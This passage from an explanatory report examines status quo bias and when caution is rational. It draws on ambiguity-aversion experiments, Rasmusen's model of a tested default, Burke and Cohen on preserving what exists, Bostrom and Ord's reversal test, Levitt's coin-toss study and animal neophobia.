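Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that models like maxmin appeal to people on reflection. These models never allow choosing white when the coin is an option, and fewer people made that choice after watching both videos. The models do allow white when the coin isn't an option, and more people chose it in that case after watching the videos.

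The increase without the coin option is weak evidence that people endorse ambiguity aversion. Each group had only 44 to 60 people, and a rise from 45% to 58% could easily be chance ($p=0.14$). There was a larger difference, of 31 points, between those who saw only the video for the coin flip and those who saw both. A settled preference shouldn't change that much when people also hear the other side. In the groups without the coin option, 17% of those who watched videos said that their preferences had become less clear, compared with 3% in the groups with it. Even with the coin available, 23% of those who saw both videos chose white, which none of these models can justify.

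Ambiguity aversion can persist after people hear the arguments. According to Chen, Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that 80% of participants still showed it after reading advice about the Ellsberg problem. But group discussion tends to make choices more neutral, as Kuzmics and colleagues report in their survey of the evidence.

Their survey also covers an experiment by Jabarian and Lazarus in which people win if two draws from the same urn match. If a fraction $\omega$ of the balls are red and the rest are black, the chance of a match is

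$$\omega^2+(1-\omega)^2\ge\tfrac12,$$

so the unknown urn is at least as good as a 50:50 one. Many people choose the 50:50 urn anyway. Practice problems seemed to teach them why the unknown urn was better, but they didn't apply the lesson when they returned to the original choice. This looks more like a habit than a considered preference.

### Ambiguity aversion and mistakes with probability

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also saw support for their view in Halevy's finding that people who are averse to ambiguity also tend to have trouble valuing compound lotteries. Of the participants who valued these lotteries correctly, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity. If people who are good at probability don't mind ambiguity, the aversion looks like an error.

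Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, checked this with 84 actuaries at an international congress in Berlin and 125 students in Italy. Participants put a cash value on bets about the colour of a card. Both groups valued a bet on a deck of unknown composition about 19% less, on average, than one on a 50:50 deck. Another bet used a deck that was equally likely to be 25% or 75% red, which gives a 50% chance overall. Students valued that bet 14% less than the one on the 50:50 deck, but actuaries valued it only 2% less, a difference that may have been due to chance.

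The link Halevy found was clear among the students but not the actuaries. The correlation between marking down this compound bet and marking down the unknown deck was 0.48 for students and 0.11 for actuaries. Among participants who weren't neutral about ambiguity, 43% of actuaries and 20% of students valued the compound bets correctly.

Poor arithmetic therefore can't be the whole reason for ambiguity aversion. But Aydogan and colleagues' result doesn't show that the aversion is rational, because even skilled people can misapply a habit. Actuaries may be especially likely to have this habit, since people buying insurance often know more about their own risks than the insurer does.

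## Why a tested default can deserve extra weight

Outside the laboratory, people usually already have one of the options, such as a job, a doctor or a pension plan, whereas Ellsberg's bettors did not. Such a default might deserve extra weight for three reasons. People may have a better idea of its value than of the alternatives' value. It may have outlasted worse options. Or it may be valuable in a way that, regardless of any noise in the estimates, gives people a reason to preserve it even when they could replace it with something better.

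### A default of known value

Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, models a firm that knows what its current policy earns but has only a noisy estimate of what a new one would earn. Write $D$ for the value of the default and $V$ for the estimate of its rival. As before, true values have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and errors have standard deviation $\sigma$. The firm should switch when the rival's corrected estimate is higher than $D$:

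$$m+\frac{V-m}{1+\sigma^2/\tau^2}>D,\qquad\text{or}\qquad V>D+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\,(D-m)$$

In the running example, untried options average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the error is 15, so the last term is 2.25 times the default's lead over 50. An untried option needs an estimate of 82.5 if the agent knows that its default is worth 60, but only 17.5 if the default is worth 40. The table also gives the average value an agent gets under three rules.

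| Value of default | Estimate a rival needs | Never switch | Take estimates at face value | Shrink estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17.5 | 40.0 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| 60 | 82.5 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 60.1 |

With a default worth 60, an agent that takes estimates at face value switches 29% of the time, and when it does, it expects about 71 and gets 56.6. It would do better never to switch, and shrinkage barely improves on that. With a default worth 40, never switching loses about 10 points. Taking estimates at face value and never switching do equally well when the default is worth about 55.6.

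As with the ideal penalty, caution pays off only when the default is better than a typical untried option. If it is worse, knowing its value is a reason to leave. An agent with a poor default may not need to examine a particular rival first. Rasmusen points out that a firm with an unlucky first policy should start over, because a policy picked blindly is worth 50 on average. The figure of 17.5 applies only if the agent has just one rival to choose from.

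The margin also depends on the agent knowing the default better than the rival. If both estimates were equally noisy, shrinkage would not change their ranking, and the rival would need no margin.

Whether the default deserves extra weight also depends on how the values of new policies are distributed. In one of Rasmusen's examples, the default is worth 100, new policies are equally likely to be worth anything from 93 to 103, and estimates are never off by more than 2. The default is worth more than the average new policy, which is worth 98. But a new policy estimated at 100 is equally likely to be worth more or less than 100, so the firm needs no extra margin.

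Rasmusen also asks whether risk aversion would explain the same behaviour. Suppose a manager with a default worth 100 refuses a new policy estimated at 110, and the true values of new policies and the errors in their estimates both have a standard deviation of 15. If new policies average 90, a risk-neutral manager would be indifferent between the two options. If they average 100, the manager would refuse only if he or she demanded about four times as much compensation for risk as stock-market investors do.

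### How selection raises a default's value

A default could come to be better than the typical untried option in more than one way. The firm may have picked it from several candidates, or, as Rasmusen suggests, firms that began with poor policies may have gone out of business. How much extra weight it deserves depends on how strict the selection was. These figures again use the running example:

| How the default was selected | Average value | Estimate a rival needs |
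|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.0 | 50 |
| Options worth less than 40 died out | 52.9 | 59 |
| It had the highest of five noisy estimates | 56.5 | 71 |
| Options worth less than 50 died out | 58.0 | 76 |
| It was the best of five after a full trial | 61.6 | 88 |

An agent can use the last column without knowing what its own default is worth. If it knows only that somebody tried five options and kept the best, it should expect the default to be worth 61.6. For the same reason, a newcomer can sensibly follow local practice without understanding it.

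But the rival option may also have been tested. If a similar firm settled on it after trying five options of its own, it is also worth 61.6 on average, and the agent has no reason to favour its own default unless conditions differ between the two firms.

Successful firms should be the most cautious. A default worth 70 would justify turning down any rival with an estimate below 115, which is very unlikely to turn up. Rasmusen proves that the more successful of two firms should demand a larger margin, and that it will be less likely to improve on the industry's best practice. (The proof assumes that neither firm's policy affects the other's profits.)

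This might explain the common complaint that managers require too high a return on new investments. Hayes and Garvin wrote in 1982 that companies were demanding pretax returns of 30% or more from new projects when they were actually earning less than 20%. In Rasmusen's account, the gap could correct for inflated forecasts, but the evidence he cites is mixed. World Bank staff forecast average returns of 29% for projects in 1980, while later estimates averaged 16%. At one large company, however, 26 forecasts for new products and processes were too optimistic and 25 were too pessimistic. Rasmusen suggests unusually fast growth in the 1960s may have made even sound forecasts look too pessimistic.

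### Inherited institutions

Edmund Burke made the best-known case for trusting what has survived. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he attacked the revolutionaries for trying to design a government from first principles. Burke thought that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over the centuries. In this report's terms, a reformer's estimate is very noisy, while an inherited institution is the outcome of many trials that no living person saw.

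The argument assumes that earlier generations tried variations, noticed which ones worked and could drop the rest. This is more plausible for farming methods or commercial customs than for constitutions. A country tries only a few constitutions, one at a time, and may keep any that avoids disaster. This kind of selection is closer to the second row of the table than to the last.

Brennan and Hamlin (2004), in *Analytic Conservatism*, also treat a bias towards the status quo as a key part of the conservative disposition, and ask when it would be good for many people to have it. Taylor (2013), in *Analytic radicalism*, describes their argument as relying on a concave value function, meaning that each further improvement in institutions adds less value than the one before.

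Suppose a country's institutions have a quality of 100, and people value institutions at the square root of their quality, so the current ones are worth 10. A reform is equally likely to change the quality to 64 or to 136. The average quality stays at 100, but the average value falls to about 9.8. People who don't mind risk to value itself will still act as if averse to risk when they consider the reform.

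This argument doesn't depend on the default having survived a selection process. It would favor keeping even an institution that arose by accident, as long as the reform isn't expected to improve quality by much. For the same reason, it can't justify the large margins that follow from a demanding trial.

Taylor objects that people may be able to leave. If they can move to another country that they value at 9, the reform gives them either 9 or 11.7, an average of 10.3, and is now worth trying. But if the costs of moving bring the value of leaving below about 8.3, the original institutions are better again. In *Analytic conservatism and analytic radicalism*, Brooks (2015) re-examines both arguments and identifies implicit assumptions in them.

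### When survival is poor evidence

An option can also survive because it would be difficult to replace. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give the examples of the standard typewriter keyboard and non-metric measurement in the United States. The survival of such a convention shows at most that no alternative is better by enough to justify the switch. If switching means losing 20 points, a default worth 40 can survive even when everyone knows that a rival is worth 59.

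People sometimes stay with a tested option without comparing it with the alternative. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a model by Schmalensee in which a consumer picks one of two brands at random, finds that it works and never tries the other. The brand has passed a test of reliability, but the consumer has no evidence that it is the better of the two.

Loyalty to a product can reveal little about whether people like it more than its rivals. For a set of beer advertisements in 1980, the brewer Schlitz recruited confirmed Budweiser drinkers, each of whom had sworn to drinking at least two six-packs a week, and gave them both beers in unmarked containers on live television. Between 45% and 55% preferred Schlitz. Although these people knew Budweiser well, about half of them liked the rival at least as much when they couldn't see the label.

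A default may have been selected under conditions that have since changed. When the West German government had to move a small town to make way for a mine, its planners offered dozens of layouts for the new site, and the townspeople chose one very like the winding plan of the old town. Burke might have approved, since centuries of use had shaped that plan, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser think it was probably very inefficient for twentieth-century life.

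An arrangement may also last because it suits people with the power to keep it in place, and then its survival is evidence of its value to them. Everyone else's approval doesn't settle whether it serves them well either. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, discusses Amartya Sen's observation that people who live under domination may come to prefer it as a way of coping, and argues that they still have good reasons not to want it. Their stated satisfaction would be weaker evidence than a trial in which they could have left.

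### Valuing what already exists

In an essay published in 2012, the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued on other grounds that people have some reason to preserve an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something of equal or somewhat greater value. Nebel illustrates this with the biblical story of Job, whose children are killed and who later has ten more. Job has reason to regret the loss of his old family, however good the new one is.

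This argument would hold even if estimates contained no noise. Suppose an agent knows for certain that its default is worth 60 and that the rival is worth 62. The agent has no inflated estimate to correct, and the default's record doesn't help, because it is only evidence of a value the agent already knows. But if the default is a great painting or an old college, Cohen's reason for keeping it still applies. It would apply even if the default were worse than a typical replacement, and it wouldn't weaken as the agent learned more about the rival.

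Nebel concludes that status quo bias, by which Nebel means a preference for the status quo and not necessarily a mistake, is fully rational in some cases, but only when the existing thing is valuable. Nebel imagines a genie offering to switch Britain to driving on the right, with no accidents, expense or confusion. The mere fact that people now drive on the left doesn't seem to be a reason to refuse.

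Philosophers disagree about whether Cohen's argument works. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, reports Samuel Scheffler's objection that a painter could care about particular paintings and still be willing to destroy one of her own to make another. She would value particular things rather than value in general, as Cohen recommends, without preferring those that already exist.

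*Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) makes the related criticism that Cohen's examples don't favour his view over more ordinary ones, and proposes a better test that compares two histories of the universe. In one, a valuable object has always existed and then ceases to exist. In the other, it comes into existence at that same moment and lasts forever. Anyone who prefers the second, apart from any benefit to themselves, has some sympathy with Cohen's view. Quigley doubts that this preference is strong or common enough to explain why nearly everyone is reluctant to replace what they have.

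Quigley's explanation is that people become attached to the things in their lives, and that breaking an attachment hurts. Quigley adds that a contented life involves some willingness to accept what one has, since a person always looking for a better spouse or home may be less happy even if the search succeeds. On this account, an agent could count much of the case for keeping things as an ordinary downside of switching. Unlike Cohen's argument, Quigley's explanation also covers things of little value that someone is attached to.

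### Defaults without a record

Samuelson and Zeckhauser rotated the default in their questionnaires, so that each option was the default for some students but not for others. Whether an option was the default therefore carried no information about its quality.

It still affected choices. When students had to choose among four ways of dividing a safety budget, 18% picked a 70–30 split if no option was the default. The share rose to 52% when the 70–30 split was the existing policy and was 16% when another split was. Across all the questions, if a share $N$ of students chose an option when there was no default, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated the other shares as

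$$\text{as the default: } 0.17+0.83N,\qquad \text{as an alternative to it: } 0.83N.$$

Making an option the default raises its share from 10% to 25% if it is unpopular, but only from 90% to 92% if it is very popular. We would see these figures if 17% of students took the default whatever it was and the rest ignored the default label. We could also see them if many students gave the label a little weight and it decided only the close calls.

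The students may have thought that the default had a track record. Samuelson and Zeckhauser accept that someone who knew little about the safety budget could reasonably assume that an earlier official had chosen the existing split for a good reason. In another question, students divided scarce water between a town and its farmers after learning how much a previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when the commissioner had given it 300,000. Their average rose by about a quarter as much as the commissioner's figure, which would be sensible if the commissioner had known something they didn't.

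This defence applies less well to car colour, because an earlier choice is little evidence of which colour someone else will like. In the original experiment, the default colour had a clear advantage only when there were four colours to choose from. Red, for example, was chosen by 53% of participants when it was the default, 22% when there was no default and 15% when another colour was the default.

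Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 Americans. They found strong support for the bias in the questions about the safety budget, an inherited portfolio and a choice between college jobs, but not in the one about car colour. In each of the first three, participants could have imagined that the default had something in its favour. A previous official had set the budget, a relative had chosen the investments, and people might assume they knew more about the college where they already worked. One failed replication is weak evidence for this explanation, and Xiao and colleagues doubt that participants read much into the scenarios.

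Students also stuck with defaults that they had chosen themselves under different conditions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked them to lease aircraft for a regional airline for two years, and they could change the fleet between years at no cost. In the clearest version, 87% chose a large fleet when the first year's forecast was good. When the good forecast came in the second year, after a bad one, only 66% chose a large or nearly large fleet. Other versions had weaker results, and one showed a slight effect in the opposite direction.

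### Defaults that people have lived with

People usually have some experience with their real-life defaults. Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared Harvard employees who had joined a health plan before 1980 with those who first joined one in 1985 or 1986. Among people aged 32 to 41, 33% of the long-standing members had the traditional Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with 12% of the newcomers. Many long-standing members could have had good reasons to stay, since they knew how their plan worked and may not have wanted to change doctors. When the same insurer introduced a cheaper plan that still let members choose their own doctors, 466 people switched to it from the traditional plan within a year, far more than moved to other providers' plans.

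Pension choices are harder to defend in this way because many of the university staff surveyed had never tested their default. They could change how they divided future contributions between a share fund and a safer fund every year at no cost, but only 28% had ever done so. Only a third thought their original choice had been an informed one, and a quarter called it a guess.

Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, looked for the same pattern in household electricity. They asked California customers, some with more reliable service than others, which combination of reliability and price they would prefer. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) report in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* that 60.2% of the customers with reliable service preferred what they already had, as did 58.3% of those with less reliable service.

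Households don't normally choose how reliable their supply is, so selection can't explain why both groups were so satisfied. They knew their own service well, and those with frequent power cuts may have adapted to them. But knowledge alone should lead people to reject a poor default as often as it leads them to keep a good one. Unless each group had adapted to its own service, or the groups had different needs, there was no good reason for a majority in both to prefer what they had.

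## The reversal test and other ways to detect status quo bias

The electricity survey gave reason to suspect bias because it covered two groups with different defaults, and most people in each group preferred their own. Often everyone has the same default, so there is no second group to compare. For these cases, Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suggested comparing a person's views of two opposite changes. Their main example is a safe, affordable genetic treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many people expect such a treatment to do more harm than good, perhaps because people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord asked whether this judgement comes from status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

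### Opposing change in both directions

Suppose someone thinks that raising a quantity would make things worse. The reversal test is to ask them about lowering it. If they think that would also make things worse, they are claiming that its current level is a local optimum, meaning that any small change from it is harmful. Few levels of a quantity are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who opposes both changes should explain why, and that we should suspect status quo bias if they can't.

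We can roughly estimate how unlikely the coincidence is. Suppose a quantity can lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and outcomes get steadily worse with distance from a single best level, at the same rate on either side. Moving the quantity by 1 point is harmful in both directions only if it is already within half a point of the best level. If the current level is random, the probability of this is about 1%. For a move of 10 points it is about 10%, and Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less decisive for large changes. The probability is much higher if past adjustments have left the quantity near the best level. With a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, a move of 5 points is harmful in both directions 99% of the time.

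The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the reversal test to its own view in a report on extending human life. The council worried that much longer lives might be worth less and wondered whether people already live too long, but wrote that it would not favour shorter lives either. It also denied that the present average was ideal. Bostrom and Ord think it owed readers an argument for this position. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement partly because it gives parents too much control over their children, and he seems to think they already have too much. His view may therefore pass the test, which would remove one reason to suspect bias but wouldn't show that he is right.

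### Four possible explanations

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to defend opposing both changes. The first is that evolution has already produced the best level. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, but they think it is much less plausible for intelligence, because modern life makes different demands and some of the old disadvantages of a large brain have shrunk. Food is plentiful, for example, and surgeons can deliver babies whose heads are too big for the birth canal. Evolution also favours traits that help people reproduce, and those traits don't always make their lives better.

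Another defence is that the change would be too disruptive. If people became more intelligent, schools would have to rewrite their curricula and some games would become too easy. Bostrom and Ord reply that this disruption would happen only once, while the benefits would last. They accept the defence for a treatment that makes everyone four inches taller, since buildings and clothes fit people of the current height and the extra height has no obvious benefit that would justify replacing them.

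Someone might also admit that the current level of intelligence isn't the best but argue that the possible losses from changing it are much larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord answer that the unforeseen results could be very good, and that cleverer people might be better at preventing disasters such as pandemics. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are, unable to foresee literature or science. The example is a little too convenient, because we already know the change turned out well for us. A fair sample would also include changes that seemed just as promising but went badly.

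The last defence relies on person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who already exist or will exist regardless of our choice, and have no general moral reason to create happier people in place of others. On this view, parents might have no duty to have cleverer children. Bostrom and Ord point out that existing people could still benefit from cures those children discover. The view also gives people little reason to refuse a treatment for themselves. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be foolish to lower their own intelligence by eating lead paint, so they should either welcome a small increase or explain why their present level is best.

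### The poisoned water supply

The double reversal test is meant to take all these defences into account at once. Bostrom and Ord describe a chemical that gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would presumably want to use it. Many years later the chemical starts to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they were originally unless they act. The question is whether they should put poison back in the water to prevent this.

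If that seems absurd, then at the second decision we think it better to let intelligence rise than to keep it where it is. Letting it rise leads to the same result as giving the therapy to people whose water was never poisoned, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for doing that too. "Status quo" can mean either the present level of a quantity or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes, and the story separates the two. Preserving the present level requires the therapy at first but more poison later, and hardly anyone is attached enough to the present level to want that.

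The test doesn't always favour change. If growth hormone had prevented a fall in average height, and the cause of the fall then went away, people might sensibly stop taking the hormone and stay as tall as before.

By the time the poison disappears, people have lived with the gene therapy for years and know much more about its side effects than they did when they decided whether to accept it. This doesn't affect Bostrom and Ord's example, because they assume the therapy is medically safe. With a real treatment, much of the doubt would be about safety, so someone could reasonably refuse it when it was new and see no reason to undo it later. People also can't learn much from the example about life at the higher level of intelligence, which nobody in it has experienced yet.

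### Whether uncertainty favours the status quo

Bostrom and Ord doubt that uncertainty by itself gives any reason to resist a change, at least for someone who cares only about consequences. They are right that it favours the status quo only if the expected losses from the change exceed the expected gains, but uncertainty can affect which is larger.

Suppose the harm done by a quantity is the square of its distance from the best level, and the best level is equally likely to be 10 points above or 10 points below the current one. The harm is now 100. Moving 2 points in the right direction reduces it to 64, while moving 2 points in the wrong direction raises it to 144. Since each direction is equally likely to be right, a 2-point move either way raises the expected harm to 104. So an agent can be certain that the current level is wrong and still be right to oppose changing it in either direction.

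This exception to the reversal test is real but narrow. A 2-point move is worth making once the agent is more than 55% sure which direction is right, and a 1-point move once the agent is more than 52.5% sure. The expected harm from changing is also slight. Someone who thinks a small loss of intelligence would be a serious harm can't use this defence, because they already have a firm view about which direction is worse.

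The optimizer's curse is a reason to expect less from a proposed change, but not a general reason to resist it. Reformers usually propose the change that looks best, so its estimate is probably too high. Suppose the values of possible changes, relative to leaving things alone, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 15. On average, the best-looking of twenty changes will have an estimate of about 34 and a true value of about 10, so it is still worth making.

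The correction reverses the decision only when there is another reason not to change. If switching loses 5 points, the estimate has to be above 16. The estimate also has to be higher when the default is better than the typical alternative. Extra suspicion is also reasonable when advocates choose which evidence to show. If they commission five independent estimates of a worthless change and publish only the highest, the change will appear to be worth about 17 points.

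The curse is an even weaker defence of the status quo in a reversal test. For a small change, an increase usually does about as much good as a decrease does harm, so a single estimate covers both. Shrinking that estimate towards zero makes the better direction look less attractive, but it can't make both directions bad. Once a risk-neutral agent has corrected the estimate for noise and for how advocates chose it, any remaining uncertainty gives the agent no further reason to refuse the change. Bostrom and Ord's claim therefore holds for corrected estimates, but some resistance may be justified when the estimate is uncorrected.

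### Critics of the test

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify the test and clarify the burden of proof. The paper also argues that they missed one way to meet that burden and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think. G. A. Cohen's argument for preserving existing valuable things would add a fifth defence to their four. Someone who accepts this argument could oppose changing human nature in either direction without believing that human nature is already ideal. Bostrom and Ord can reply that they presented the four as the best they could find and left room for others. They also limit the test to quantities that vary continuously, so it doesn't apply to choices such as which side of the road to drive on.

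Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects that Bostrom and Ord offer a false choice between believing that human nature is already optimal and endorsing enhancement. Nordmann also accuses them of reversing the burden of proof. People who warned about global warming had to produce evidence of the threat, whereas Bostrom and Ord expect an explanation from those who decline to prepare for a technology that may never exist. The best reply is that the reversal test applies only to people who have judged that the change would be bad. They should be able to give reasons for that judgement, but someone who thinks the question isn't worth asking yet can decline to answer.

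Nordmann's more interesting objection is that a human being isn't a collection of separate quantities that engineers can improve one by one. If the parts depend on one another and are well adjusted to one another, raising or lowering any one of them could do damage. Dependence alone isn't enough, because turning one screw in a badly tuned engine may help even though its parts depend on one another. A critic who could show that human intelligence is well matched to the rest of human life would be giving the kind of explanation that Bostrom and Ord ask for.

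Clarke also cites a 2009 chapter by Christian Weidemann on the onus of proof in applied ethics, whose subtitle refers to uncovering "status quo and other biases". The reversal test is designed to detect only status quo bias, and Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters of a bias towards the new. A mirror-image test could be used to look for that bias in people who welcome both an increase and a decrease, since they are claiming that the current level is unusually bad. But few people would fail it, because those who are enthusiastic about a change tend to want it in only one direction.

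In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen defends status quo bias. People evolved to feel uneasy about change, and Janhonen thinks this unease may be useful overall, even if nobody can say why and it is wrong in some cases. Testing it on one quantity at a time could miss that benefit. This is close to the idea that caution is a good habit for an agent with noisy estimates, and it is a fair objection to treating every unexplained preference as a mistake. But if unexplained caution always counted as hidden wisdom, people could not discover that they were too cautious. A habit that works on average works better with exceptions for cases where people can see that it doesn't fit.

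### Letting a coin decide

Researchers can test caution more directly, for decisions that many people face, by getting some people to change at random and seeing how they fare. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) did this with a website for people struggling to decide. Visitors chose a question, such as whether to quit their job, and tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things alone for at least that long. In about a year the site collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about breaking up with a partner. Levitt surveyed people two and six months later.

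Many of them obeyed the coin. For important decisions, people who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely to report making the change than people who got tails. Six months later, those who had made an important change rated their happiness about 1 point higher on a 10-point scale than those who hadn't. They may have differed in other ways, however, so Levitt used the coin to estimate the effect of changing:

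$$\text{effect of changing}=\frac{\text{happiness after heads}-\text{happiness after tails}}{\text{share changing after heads}-\text{share changing after tails}}$$

The published estimates imply that, for important decisions, people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier at six months. Dividing by 0.112 gives an effect of about 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.4), which applies only to people whose choice depended on the coin. The estimate at two months was 0.6 and could easily be due to chance. Less important decisions had no clear effect on happiness at either point.

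The experiment comes close to measuring whether people's ambiguity penalties are the right size. People willing to let a coin influence their decision presumably face a close call, where the best fixed penalty would leave both options equally good on average. If those who change end up happier, their penalty was too large. Risk aversion could justify some penalty, and happiness after six months isn't all people care about, but 2 points of happiness would be a lot to give up for safety.

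There are several reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. The estimate for quitting a job is 5.2 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 9.7, on a scale only nine points long. Because the coin changed so few important decisions, a small error in the difference in happiness between people who got heads and people who got tails becomes a large error in the estimated effect. If getting heads cheered people up by 0.1 points without changing what they did, it would add 0.9 points to the estimate.

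Many people also never answered the later survey. In the working-paper version of *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) checked for bias using reports from friends and relatives whom some participants had named. At six months, 75% of those who had followed the coin on an important decision replied, compared with 68% of those who hadn't. Levitt estimated that this difference might explain a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on behaviour. He found no sign that happy people who got heads were especially likely to reply, which would have been a more serious problem. Levitt calls the results "merely suggestive".

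The participants were unusual too. Most had heard of the study through *Freakonomics*, the popular economics franchise that Levitt co-founded, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. Perhaps they put off obvious changes for too long. Levitt argues that such people would have been much happier within two months, but the two-month estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of 1.5 points.

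People wondering whether to leave a job or a partner may also have a worse default than most. If so, the calculations for a poor default favour change, and the result wouldn't show that people with good jobs are too cautious. This explanation has little support in the data, since the estimated effect at six months was about 2 points both for people who were less happy than average before the toss and for those who were happier. But both estimates are rough, and general happiness is an imperfect guide to the quality of a job.

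Nobody could run this kind of experiment on a change that a whole society makes once, such as genetic enhancement. The reversal tests still apply there, and they can show that a person's reasons don't support opposing change in both directions. But someone may oppose a change for poor reasons and still be right, so the tests can't show that the change is good. They also can't detect excessive caution in someone who opposes a change in one direction and would welcome its opposite.

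A randomised trial can reveal excessive caution even when people have plausible reasons for staying put, because it measures how their choices turn out. But it gives only an average for the people who took part. Someone who likes their job and has a tempting offer elsewhere can't learn from Levitt's coin tossers whether to accept it, and has more reason than they did to suspect that the offer looks better than it is.

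## Avoidance of novelty in animals and models of its evolution

Animals that are too bold or too timid tend to leave fewer descendants, so animals' habits may be a rough guide to how much caution is useful. Many species avoid new things, but this doesn't show that they are correcting for noisy estimates. A simpler explanation is that some mistakes are far worse than others.

### How biologists measure neophobia

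Biologists usually measure neophobia as a delay. They compare how long an animal takes to eat familiar food with and without a strange object beside it. In other tests, they offer the animal a new food or access to a new area. In *Fear of the new?* (Szabo and Ringler, 2022), geckos hesitated to attack new prey, to feed near new objects and to enter a new space.

Neophobia usually fades as the animal gets used to the new thing. Dietary conservatism is a refusal to eat a new food that continues after the fear has gone. *Don't You Know That I'm Toxic?*, a study of how wild birds learn to avoid warning colours, describes earlier work in which blue tits kept rejecting new foods after they had stopped fearing them. According to *Migratory New World Blackbirds (Icterids) Are More Neophobic*, dietary conservatism has more effect than neophobia on whether an animal adds a food to its diet. One possible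 reason dietary conservatism lasts longer is that an animal can learn that a new berry is safe to stand near by watching it, but can't learn whether it is poisonous that way.

A delay can have causes other than fear. Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, point out that biologists disagree about how to define and measure neophobia, and that a strong enough desire for food can override fear. They suggest this may be why one experiment found no neophobia in wild rats. *Novelty at second glance*, a meta-analysis of tests with new objects, found that individual animals behave fairly consistently when retested, but results vary widely between studies even within one species. Researchers also call similar behaviour neophobia when the object is near food, and shyness or lack of exploration when it isn't.

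### When one mistake costs far more than another

Suppose a safe meal is worth 1 point to an animal and a poisonous one costs 50. If the chance of poison is $p$, eating is worth on average

$$(1-p)\cdot 1-50p=1-51p,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is below 1/51, or about 2%. An animal that faces a 3% chance of poison should therefore go hungry, even though 97 in 100 such foods are safe. Someone who watched it refuse one harmless food after another might easily conclude that it was too timid.

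The animal in this calculation knows the odds exactly, so it has no noise-inflated estimate to correct. Its caution comes entirely from the payoffs, and if they were reversed, it should take risks instead. For example, if a starving animal loses 50 points by refusing a safe meal and only 1 by eating a poisonous one, it should eat anything with less than a 98% chance of being poisonous.

A small first bite changes the sum. Suppose the animal eats a tenth of the food, waits, and finishes the rest only if it doesn't feel ill. If the harm is proportional to the dose, poison now costs 5 points instead of 50, and the animal should try the food whenever

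$$(1-p)-5p>0,$$

which means any chance of poison below 1/6, or about 17%. If a tenth of the dose costs only 1 point, the limit rises to 50%. This works only if the poison acts quickly and a small dose isn't deadly. An animal that wants to know whether a strange smell comes from a predator has no equally safe way to find out.

Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, made this reasoning the basis of a general theory called error management. When one kind of error has worse consequences than the opposite kind, natural selection should favour making the less serious error more often. Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Error*, give the example that mistaking a stick for a snake does little harm, while the opposite mistake can be fatal.

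Error management explains why an animal would act as if snakes were common, but the animal need not overestimate how common they are. It could have an accurate belief and a low threshold for acting on it. An animal with both an exaggerated belief and a low threshold would allow for the same danger twice and be too cautious. In *Is optimism optimal?*, Houston, Trimmer and colleagues make the related complaint that biologists who call animals optimistic or pessimistic often define the terms poorly, and that some apparent biases disappear once they work out what the animal should be maximising.

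### How many unfamiliar prey to try

A predator that attacks an unfamiliar insect may get a meal, and also learns something about other insects of that kind. Tom Sherratt (2011), in *The Optimal Sampling Strategy for Unfamiliar Prey*, worked out when the predator should stop attacking them. In his model, the predator uses Bayes' rule to revise its beliefs about how many of the insects are toxic and how often it will meet them. Sherratt found the best stopping point by working backwards from the last encounter, when new information is no longer useful.

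In a simplified version, the predator gains 1 point for attacking an edible insect, loses 1 point for attacking a toxic one, and initially considers every possible share of edible insects equally likely. Its first attack has an average payoff of zero, so it is worth making for the information. If that insect is toxic, the chance that the next one is edible falls to 1/3, and another attack loses a third of a point on average. Working backwards shows that the predator should attack again if it expects at least 11 more encounters, counting the current one. After two toxic insects in a row, it would need to expect more than 20.

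Sherratt found that predators should try more of a common kind of prey before giving up on it, and should avoid an unfamiliar kind altogether if it seems rare. In the simplified version of the model, if attacking a toxic insect loses the predator 50 points instead of 1, even a first attack is a mistake unless the predator expects to meet at least 2,500 insects of that kind.

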